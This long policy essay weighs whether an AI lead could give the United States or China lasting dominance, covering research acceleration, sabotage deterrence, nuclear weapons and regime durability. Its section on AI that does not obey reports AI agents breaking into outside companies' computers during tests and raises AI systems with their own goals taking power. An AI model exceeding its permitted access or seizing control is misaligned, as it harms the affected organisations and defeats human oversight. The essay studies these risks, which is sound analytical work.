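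The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing twice as fast as the calibration assumes, the return to research is half as large, and the threshold rises from 15 to about 31 percent. On the other hand, the 9 percent figure seems to be increasing. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists, write in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

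They also discuss bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration, such as a shortage of data or of chips for experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. A shortage of chips would make runaway progress less likely everywhere, but it would hurt Chinese laboratories more than American ones, because they have about a sixteenth of the compute. The United States would therefore be less likely to leap far ahead and more likely to stay somewhat ahead.

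Time is another limit, because developers have to train and test each model before it can help build the next one, even if AI has all the ideas. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability could head for infinity at a definite date only if the time taken by each round of this feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord finds that progress can still be faster than exponential without reaching this extreme.

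### What a six-month lead is worth

Faster progress can make a lead more valuable even if it doesn't make it longer. Suppose China follows exactly the same path as the United States, six months behind. The lag never changes, but the ratio between the two countries' capabilities depends on how fast both are improving:

```
ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)
```

| Lead | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
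|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 9 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 times | 512 times |

The meaning of a ratio of 64 depends on what has been doubling. If the length of the tasks that a model can complete has been doubling, the leader's model can do a job that takes a person three months, while the rival's can do a job that takes a day. At a ratio of 2.8, the leader's model can do a job that takes just under three days. Neither ratio measures how much stronger the leader's army is.

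The table also shows that a follower can gain a lot by catching up a little. When capability doubles every month, cutting the lag from six months to three reduces the leader's advantage from 64 times to 8. Followers may also benefit from shared research. In Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that organisations share can make the whole field accelerate even when no single organisation could do so alone. If a leader that cannot accelerate alone publishes its methods, its rivals accelerate too, but if it keeps them secret, it may lose the acceleration.

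### From better software to superiority

A country that got far ahead in software would still have to turn that lead into weapons or wealth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve quickly at AI research without improving much at other work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine-tenths of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

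Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it or dominating the newest industry matters much less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, and to a broad supply of mechanical engineers who could use them. Japan led in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

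On this theory, a six-month lead in frontier models matters little, because reorganising an economy takes decades. The theory doesn't imply that China will win, since Ding argued in 2023 that China was much worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. China's 602 million users of generative AI and its rapid installation of robots suggest that it has improved, although personal uses of chatbots, such as asking for recipes, are not the kind of adoption Ding means.

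The best reply to Ding is that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and, as with the steam engine, redesign factories around them. AI that can do most intellectual work could do some of the redesigning and training itself, so the past may be a poor guide to how fast it spreads. But someone would still have to build the machines and persuade managers to change how they work.

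This also supports the view that industrial capacity matters more than software. China makes nearly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about a sixth. A better drone design is worth more to a country that can make a million of the drones. The political scientist James Fearon makes a related argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for the RAND Corporation (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects a delay between any brilliant idea and its military use, since engineers have to build the weapon and soldiers have to train with it. The most important military effect of AI may therefore be on the arms industry. He thinks the winner there will be the country that is best at solving political and organisational problems, which isn't necessarily the one with the best AI.

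The industrial argument is most convincing if the lead is short, because no country can build a shipyard in six months, even with better software. If the leader stays far ahead for ten years, though, it could use AI to design automated factories and could also draw on the factories of its allies, including Japan, South Korea and Germany. China's present advantage in manufacturing would then matter much less.

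Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they don't require factories. An AI system that finds flaws in software could be useful within days. Fearon accepts that a country could greatly strengthen its conventional forces for a while if AI let it disable an enemy's communications and keep its own secure, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. A general might also hesitate to rely on such an attack, because testing it in advance would warn the other side.

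### Copying and theft

The leader would also have to achieve superiority before others catch up. Chinese laboratories have been good at catching up, partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A leader could make this harder by keeping its best models for its own use. Stealing a model's weights would be more valuable than distilling its answers, because the thief would have the model itself. But running the model takes chips, so a country with little compute would get less out of it than the owner does.

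Foreign-policy experts disagree sharply about how easily others will reach the frontier. Brandt and Segal's survey drew 362 responses between April and June 2026. Forty-six percent expected frontier capability to be in two or three hands in 2035, while 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent placed their answer near the middle of the scale. More than 60 percent thought the nationalisation of a leading laboratory, or a serious accident, would concentrate the technology, and more than 65 percent thought an open release of a frontier model would spread it.

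The small majority (54 percent) for wider diffusion depends on the oldest respondents. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, about 57 percent expected concentration. No age group is obviously more reliable than another, but the 54 percent is weak evidence for wider diffusion.

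The sample was also narrow, drawn from the council's own members and from foreign-policy institutes linked to it. Of those who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides almost no evidence of what Chinese experts expect. Although the question was largely technical, only 39 percent of respondents called themselves familiar with technical developments in AI, compared with 73 percent for international relations. Concentration would not be enough for a decisive advantage, because if the two or three actors include one in the United States and one in China, each may be able to hold the other back.

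### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals can also try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A government would first spy on a rival that seemed close to AI capable of dominating it. It could then ruin the rival's training runs with cyberattacks and, if nothing else worked, bomb its data centres. Because each major power can do this to the others, none can safely try to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position.

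If they are right, the argument for a decisive advantage fails even if AI progress does accelerate. But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, and a data centre that is about to automate AI research looks the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions. A company could also spread its work over many sites. And a Chinese threat to bomb a data centre in Texas isn't very credible, because carrying it out would mean war with a country that has thousands of nuclear warheads.

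Covert sabotage is more believable, though it might cause a delay of only a few months. As the table shows, even that could matter a great deal when progress is fast. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller discusses how a country could avert such attacks. It could hide and harden its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rivals a share of the technology. Threatening to retaliate is the weakest of these against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also stresses that governments act on what they believe, so a false report that a rival was about to make a breakthrough could provoke an attack as easily as a true one. The possibility of sabotage therefore lowers the chance of dominance and raises the risk of war.

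### Nuclear weapons

Fearon makes the strongest objection to the idea that AI could let one great power rule another. Nuclear weapons changed war between great powers because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. For example, the United States can't safely invade North Korea, even though North Korea's economy is tiny.

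A country could escape this only with a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. For a first strike, AI would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead, and thousands of pieces of equipment would then have to work the first time without a realistic test. The other side could add decoys, randomise its movements and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, it could keep them in large inland lakes. A defence would have to stop bombs smuggled in by ship or lorry as well as missiles.

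China has around 600 nuclear warheads by most outside estimates, and both sides would have to assume that some would survive an attack. Fearon admits that his argument would fail against AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he adds that other problems might then be worse than nuclear weapons. A more ordinary difficulty is that countermeasures take years to build. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a government that feared losing its deterrent in the meantime might be tempted to attack first.

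Fearon seems right that a lead in AI wouldn't let either the United States or China conquer the other. But a country can gain a lot of control over others without conquering them. A government can credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, but hardly when a foreign company cuts off access to its models. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some have no nuclear ally either. Fearon also thinks that AI-guided missiles could help a country seize marginal territory, and mentions the possibility that China would try to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The country that leads in AI might therefore gain a great deal of power over smaller countries while its main rival remained independent.

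### What the winner would do next

A country with superior power still has to decide to use it. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen asks Americans who want to beat China to AGI what they would do afterwards. He assumes that they get there a year or two ahead and that China, seeing that AGI is possible, then starts its own crash programme. The winner could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubts that anyone has a plan or could be sure that their government would follow it.

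Growth alone would change little in a year. If the American economy grew by 10 percent and China's by 4 percent, the American economy would be only about 6 percent larger relative to China's. The other options require either attacking a nuclear power or bargaining with it. Gwern compares this with the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and Gwern thinks such an attack could at least in theory have preserved the monopoly. The United States didn't attack, and the Soviet Union got its own bomb.

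This history is a good reason to doubt that a leader would use its advantage, but it is only one case, and a different government in 1945 might have acted differently. Gwern also assumes that the rival can catch up. If capability doubled every month, a country with a year's lead would have AI more than 4,000 times as capable as its rivals', and it might find ways to stop them without using bombs. If capability doubled every four months, the same lead would make its AI only 8 times as capable, and Gwern's doubts would seem justified.

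### Who would be in command

Calling a country the "leader" in AI leaves open who would make these choices. In China the chain of command is fairly clear, with the CCP at the top. Chinese companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's, but Segal considers the stability of their relationship one of China's advantages over the United States.

The party has shown that it can discipline its largest technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma had criticised the regulators in a speech the month before, and he then largely disappeared from public view. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. These powers make it hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory openly refusing to give the government its best model. But officials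 might not recognise an important breakthrough when it happened, and a delay of a few months could matter.

The United States has no such chain of command, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's response to the company's refusal to allow such uses. President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and, in late February and early March 2026, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, defended the government's position in a post quoted by MeriTalk, arguing that operational control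 belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled for the company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the designation was invalid under one of the laws and that the government was unconstitutionally punishing Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

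The two courts did not disagree about whether Anthropic had meant harm, because the appeals court read its law, which governs federal purchasing, as requiring no bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the risk that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation was enough. The evidence was that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the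 case.

Even if the government wins, the designation only lets it punish Anthropic and stop using Claude. It can't use the designation to make Claude do what Anthropic refused to allow, so the Pentagon would have to get those services from another company.

The June order on foreign access was a stronger use of state power. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied the same day by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans, though it complained that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the models' safeguards.

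Together, these cases suggest that the American government can stop a company from offering its models abroad much more easily than it can make the company work for the government. It can therefore put pressure on countries that depend on American models, but that power is not enough for the deliberate campaign against a rival that a decisive advantage would require, because a company could refuse to help and a court might support it. The CCP would face fewer such obstacles, but Chinese companies have weaker models.

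These obstacles exist because governments need other people to build and operate AI for them. Fearon cites a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on the risk that a head of state, military officer or head of an AI company could build an AI workforce loyal to one person. Someone with such a workforce could do without many of the engineers, officials and soldiers who can now refuse an order. The American system would then lose much of what makes it different from the Chinese one.

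## Which Chinese government would hold control, and whether it could last

The timing of advanced AI affects who would command it in China, which could be Xi Jinping, a successor or a quite different government. If it comes around 2030, it will run on chips from factories that already exist or are under construction, and Xi may well still be in office. If it comes around 2050 or later, long-run projections of China's GDP matter much more, but China may have a different government.

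### When advanced AI might arrive

Current forecasts differ by about twenty years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the nonprofit. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In April 2025, he thought AGI was as likely as not to exist by 2028. By January 2026, he had moved that median date to December 2030. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. This is a lower bar than AGI, met when a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

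The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the slower view. The median date for the arrival of AGI was 2050 among the experts it surveyed and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80 percent likely, so they imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by mid-century.

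The difference arises partly because Kokotajlo's group forecasts what would happen if work went as fast as the technology allows, without laws or deliberate pauses to slow it. Definitions don't explain the difference, because Kokotajlo's is if anything the more demanding.

The experts' short-term forecasts also suggest that their long-term ones may be too slow. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. At 80 percent success, the length was 1.5 hours when the institute asked the experts in spring 2026, and they expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is a doubling about every seven months, which would bring eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the same experts gave 2030. Their long-term forecasts depend on a slowdown, which they may have good reasons to expect.

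Governments could also choose to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's group now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, which is a convenient middle case.

| Arrival | China's output relative to America's, PPP | In dollars | Who would rule China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 140% | about 70% | Xi, aged 77, or someone he chose |
| 2040 | about 145% | about 80% | Probably a successor, since Xi would be 87 |
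| 2050 | about 139% | about 80% | People now in their thirties and forties, under the CCP if it survives |

The PPP figures follow the Lowy Institute's projections, with an interpolated value for 2030. The dollar figures are based on the assumptions that China's growth lead shrinks steadily to zero in 2045 and that inflation and the exchange rate cancel out.

China's relative size is nearly the same at all three dates, but its rulers will probably change. In 2030, the earliest date, US leadership is less predictable than China's. The US constitution bars Donald Trump from a third term, so the president then should be someone Americans have yet to elect.

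### A leader, a party, a state or a set of values

Control can outlast a leader or a ruling party, and a party can keep control while its values change. Stalin's personal rule ended with his death in 1953, and the Soviet Communist Party's ended in 1991, but the Russian state still has the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons and its seat on the UN Security Council. In China the same party has ruled since 1949, but its values have changed a great deal, since it abolished private business under Mao and now admits billionaires as members.

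The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the persistence of values matters much more than that of any individual or regime. That seems right for the long run, because a party that ruled for a thousand years but changed its values every fifty would leave the future about as open as it is now. Values could also outlast the party that first held them.

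### How long one-party regimes last

One-party regimes last longer than other dictatorships, but still not very long. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about 9 years on average before they fell, personal dictatorships 15 and single-party regimes 23. The CCP has ruled for 77 years, far longer than that average. It has outlasted the Soviet party, which ruled for 74 years, and Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which ruled for 71.

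Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that regimes that came out of a violent social revolution, as China's did, have lasted nearly three times as long as other autocracies. They attribute this to the fighting, which left the regimes with a united party and a loyal army and destroyed the churches, landowners and rival parties that might have organised resistance.

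For a rough idea of the CCP's prospects, one can use a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993 for anything whose lifespan is unknown. It assumes that the present is a random moment in that lifespan:

```
chance of lasting t more years = age ÷ (age + t)
```

The rule gives the CCP a 95 percent chance of still ruling in 2030, 85 percent in 2040 and 76 percent in 2050. It ignores what is known about China, and in 1985 it would have given the Soviet party a 92 percent chance of ruling past 1991, the year it lost power. Still, it is a useful starting point. It gives the CCP about a 1 in 13,000 chance of ruling for another million years, so the claim that AI will make the party's rule permanent needs a very strong argument.

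If the party fell, another autocracy could replace it instead of a democracy. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in 2014 that more than half of the autocracies that had collapsed since 1946 gave way to another autocracy.

### After Xi

In 2018 China removed the two-term limit on its presidency, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader without an obvious heir. *After Xi* (2021), by Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette, described four ways his rule might end: a handover in 2022, which did not happen, a planned retirement at a later party congress, a challenge from within the leadership, or sudden death or incapacity. Naming a clear successor at the next congress, due in 2027, would make a planned retirement more believable. But it would also be risky for Xi, because ambitious officials would start to seek the heir's favor.

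If Xi died without an heir, formal votes might do little to decide who succeeded him. Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), a history of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao, attributes their outcomes largely to personal prestige, damaging information about rivals, and control of the army and security services. Within a month of Mao's death in 1976, his successor Hua Guofeng and the head of Mao's bodyguard arrested the "Gang of Four", which included Mao's widow.

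Scholars have a poor record of predicting whether China would become freer. In 1996 the economist Henry Rowen expected it to be a democracy by about 2015. Andrew Nathan argued in 2003 that the party had become resilient, partly because its successions increasingly followed rules. The party survived, but Xi set those rules aside. In *China's Future* (2016), David Shambaugh described paths that ranged from near-totalitarian rule to a semi-democracy like Singapore's, and thought the party would most likely stay repressive and slowly decline. Xi's rule has so far been closer to the repressive end of that range. That is reasonable evidence about the government of 2030 but weak evidence about 2050, since Deng Xiaoping's reforms began only two years after Mao's death.

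### Why totalitarian rule has been short

All this turnover might be due only to the technology that rulers have had. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether future totalitarian governments could avoid it (his own summary is in Econlib 2005). Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. If such regimes are short-lived by nature, they don't threaten the long-run future, but if they were merely unlucky, a later one could learn from their mistakes.

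Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian rule. A totalitarian state needs future leaders who believe in it, but while freer countries exist, the state will fall behind unless it lets those people learn from abroad. What they learn may make them stop believing. He therefore fears technology that solves the succession problem, and movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn from. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he also thinks that better surveillance and methods of controlling behaviour could make such regimes more stable.

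Caplan guessed that there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. In a simplified estimate, 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent. Neither figure rests on much data, because no totalitarian government has ever ruled the world.

Ageing may also matter less than Caplan believes. Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. Communist leaders may be an exception, though. Mao died in office, as did five of the seven men who led the Soviet Union.

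### How AI could end the turnover

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that AI could make a government permanent. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argues that institutions with such AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. It doesn't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

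Their argument begins with storing goals. A constitution leaves much unsaid, and its writers cannot answer questions about cases they never imagined. An AI system could learn a ruler's aims in great detail and apply them to new cases. Its files could then last almost indefinitely, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. Suppose each copy of the data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of independent damage before the next check. If the computers take a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 3 in a million with three copies and about 1 in 100 million with five. Keeping copies on different continents would protect against fires and earthquakes.

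Dictatorships have also needed people to carry out their orders, and many have failed when those people refused. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI soldiers and police wouldn't refuse if they had the goals the government wanted them to have. The government also wouldn't need human workers to run power stations or factories, so a general strike would not hurt it.

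Finally, the government has to survive its enemies. A government with uncontested military and economic dominance could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of an AI system watching each person. They estimate that eight Nvidia A100 chips, which cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, probably match or exceed a human brain in computing power. At that price, watching China's 1.4 billion people around the clock would cost about $123 trillion a year, almost six times China's GDP.

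The price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years, the bill would therefore be between $0.4 trillion and $20 trillion, or from about 2 percent to nearly all of China's present GDP. A regime that got advanced AI in 2030 might not be able to afford this much surveillance at first, while one that got it in 2050 probably could. Much less would probably be enough, since most people couldn't build a weapon of mass destruction.

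A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for 20 more, and then for 40. Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how the risk of losing power changes. If a regime has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, it has only about a 17 percent chance of lasting a million years, or 17 periods. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. Gott's rule gives a regime of any age a 50 percent chance of doubling that age. For rule to be permanent, AI would have to raise that chance close to 100 percent and keep it there.

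### Whether goals would stay the same

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but the economist Robin Hanson's objection to MacAskill applies to their argument too. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change. Software doesn't age either, but it stops working properly as everything around it changes.

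A stored goal can stay the same while the AI that acts on it changes, because that AI has to keep learning. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes keeping an untouched copy of the original AI. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, explain the situation to each in a different way, and compare their answers. It could also reset working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could forbid them to consider it or, in the extreme case, halt all philosophical and technological progress.

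This answers Hanson better for a static world than for a changing one. A copy from 2035 would need a very long briefing to judge a dispute in the year 3000, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict. Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years of stability on Earth, because a civilisation that gave up growth and new technology could remain stable that long.

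### Rivals that survive

If a Chinese government with rivals halted research to protect its values, the United States would overtake it. When Finnveden and colleagues argue that a government could be secure against other people, they assume it has uncontested dominance. It is doubtful that a lead in AI would let China or the United States subdue the other while both have nuclear weapons. So the most reliable protection against drift in a government's values is available mainly to one that already dominates its rivals.

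MacAskill replies that a country could still use AI to entrench a regime within its own borders. That regime could last if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. Two rival governments might even help preserve this situation by having AI enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that the other's police and military systems would obey the treaty. Such an arrangement could keep the CCP in power in China for a very long time without giving it control over anyone else.

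Rival countries that survive would also still provide the foreign examples that worry the dictators Caplan describes. Human leaders and their children might lose their faith because Californians live better, though AI officials wouldn't.

### Who gives the orders

AI could replace soldiers who refuse an order, but someone would still decide what the AI is for. If a Chinese leader makes the systems obey him alone, no one will control them when he dies unless he has named an heir, who might try to take power early. If he makes them obey the party, they need a rule for deciding who speaks for it when the Politburo splits. The outcome of the power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 depended partly on which side the head of his bodyguard took. An AI guard would have obeyed whoever controlled its instructions, and a struggle over that control could be just as dangerous.

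AI would make mass revolts much less likely to succeed, but it might not make palace coups rarer. After a coup, a new faction could give the same systems different goals. A leader could prevent this by making the goals impossible to change and letting an AI judge settle disputes, but then he couldn't correct the judge either. Rulers who have spent their lives accumulating power may be reluctant to give up that control. Extending the leader's life would postpone succession but also give his rivals more time to plot.

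### AI that does not obey

The argument also depends on AI that reliably pursues the goals its owner gives it, which nobody can yet guarantee. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies' computers during tests. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant government would face an easier version of this problem than today's laboratories do. It could use AI of roughly human ability, spend far longer checking it, and ban more capable systems that it didn't trust.

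This is plausible once a government is dominant, but it first has to become dominant, probably in a hurry and in competition with others. It can't easily choose slow, well-understood AI while a rival is using something better. If it fails, ordinary politics probably won't return, because AI systems with goals of their own might then hold power.

### Whether a secure regime would relax

A government that no longer feared revolt would have less reason to censor newspapers or arrest dissidents. It might tolerate speech that couldn't change anything. MacAskill also allows that a dictator might reflect on his values or give up power voluntarily.

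The past offers limited support for this. Khrushchev and Deng relaxed controls after a feared leader had died, and Caplan attributes part of the change to comparison with richer, freer countries. A regime that used AI to remove both succession and foreign competition would no longer have those reasons for fear, but it would also lose these reasons to relax. MacAskill also suggests that such a regime could design new AI citizens to approve of it, and would then not need to watch them. In either case, people would still lack the power to replace their rulers, even if they faced less repression in daily life.

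### American and corporate holders of power

Most of the argument applies equally to the US government. Copied files stay intact whichever government holds them, and AI soldiers could obey an unlawful order from any government. An American president with a loyal AI workforce could ignore an election without needing the help of officials and troops who might now refuse.

Forethought counts companies as well as countries among possible global hegemons. But a company has no army or territory of its own, and a government can shut off its electricity or arrest its managers. A company would have to win over the state or secretly gain control of the state's AI systems before it could rule anyone. If it did, its founder would face the same succession problem as Xi.

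Caplan's argument about succession applies less to a working democracy, which replaces its leaders regularly and doesn't need the next ones to share their predecessors' beliefs. AI could protect that arrangement too. MacAskill imagines AI enforcing institutions based on the ideals of the American constitution, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except approved ones, such as voting. Such a system would make elections permanent without determining who wins them. A Chinese government could build one too, but its leaders would have to accept that they might lose elections, whereas American leaders have had to accept this for more than two centuries.

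## How a Chinese-led future compares with the alternatives

Whether a Chinese-led future would be bad depends on what would happen otherwise, and there are at least four possibilities. Liberal democracies could lead in AI while their elections, courts and newspapers still work. An American president or company could lead after using AI to escape those checks. Several states, probably including China, could share the lead, so that none could dictate to the others. AI systems could also take over, leaving governments with little control.

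People who want the United States to win usually have working democracies in mind, while people who think the winner makes little difference tend to imagine an America without checks on power. A divided world may be more likely than either outcome. According to the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 74 percent chance in January 2026 that power would stay divided after transformative AI, up from 67 percent the previous August.

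### Living under it

The CCP has a strong record on living standards since about 1980. The World Bank estimates that nearly 800 million Chinese people have left extreme poverty, and life expectancy is about 79 years, the same as in the much richer United States. The party's earlier policies caused the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions.

The worst recent evidence comes from Xinjiang, a western region where Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples live. From 2017 the authorities held perhaps a million of them in camps without trial. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Official statistics show that the region's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019. The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres and says it opened them in response to terrorism. It announced in December 2019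 that all the trainees had graduated.

Xinjiang is also an early example of computer-aided repression. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that the police there used, and found that it flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of an American lead, describes how facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications allowed repression on a larger scale than officers alone could have managed.

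Censorship affects everyone in China. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard published the next year, developers have to show that a model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. (It must also answer at least 95 percent of a set of permitted ones, so the regulators do care about usefulness.)

It is hard to tell how much people in China mind party rule. Harvard's Ash Center reported in 2020 that 93 percent of respondents to its latest survey, in 2016, were satisfied with the central government. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) hid each person's answer by giving people a list of statements and asking only how many they agreed with. They found that between 50 and 70 percent supported the party, which is well below 93 percent but still more support than many elected governments have.

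Some utilitarians who want the United States to win still expect the average person in a Chinese-led future to live fairly well. They point out that persecuted minorities would be a tiny part of a future population of trillions. A government that no longer feared revolt could also tolerate more speech, and AI might plan an economy without the blunders of the Mao era.

The point about minorities is arithmetically correct, but Xinjiang still matters because it is the best available evidence of how the present party-state treats people who are completely in its power and whom it regards as a problem. If AI systems or simulated people turn out to have feelings, most beings in the far future might be in that position.

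There is more recent evidence against the claim about security than the histories of Khrushchev and Deng. By the 2010s China was richer, better armed and better policed than at any time since 1949, and its government became more repressive. Fear doesn't fully explain lowering birth rates and teaching children in Mandarin instead of their own language, though the government may still have felt insecure. If the leaders want assimilation for its own sake, they will still want it once they are safe, and AI would make it easier to enforce.

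The Great Leap Forward famine happened partly because local officials exaggerated their harvests and the state calculated its share of the grain from those inflated totals. A better computer would not have helped planners without accurate figures, which AI with its own sensors might be able to collect.

A Chinese-led future looks much worse for freedom than one led by working democracies, though perhaps not much worse for comfort. The difference is far smaller if the alternative is led by an American government that can ignore courts and elections, because that government would no longer be democratic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30 percent to other authoritarian ones and less than 3 percent to democracies. Although China's ruling party calls itself communist, it might not share the wealth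 from AI more evenly than American billionaires would. Official figures put income inequality in China close to the American level, and the average farmer's pension is little more than 200 yuan (about $30) a month.

In a divided world, the Chinese Communist Party could keep governing China much as it does now. The additional harm from Chinese dominance would therefore fall mainly on people outside China, and on Chinese people who might otherwise have emigrated.

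### Whether the best future stays possible

The same utilitarians object mainly that a comfortable Chinese-led future would miss out on something far better. They argue that the best futures probably differ from the present as much as the present differs from the Middle Ages, and that reaching them will take moral discoveries nobody has made yet. People make such discoveries through open argument, which the party would restrict, so civilisation would stay at a decent level. The loss would be enormous if that civilisation spread through the galaxy.

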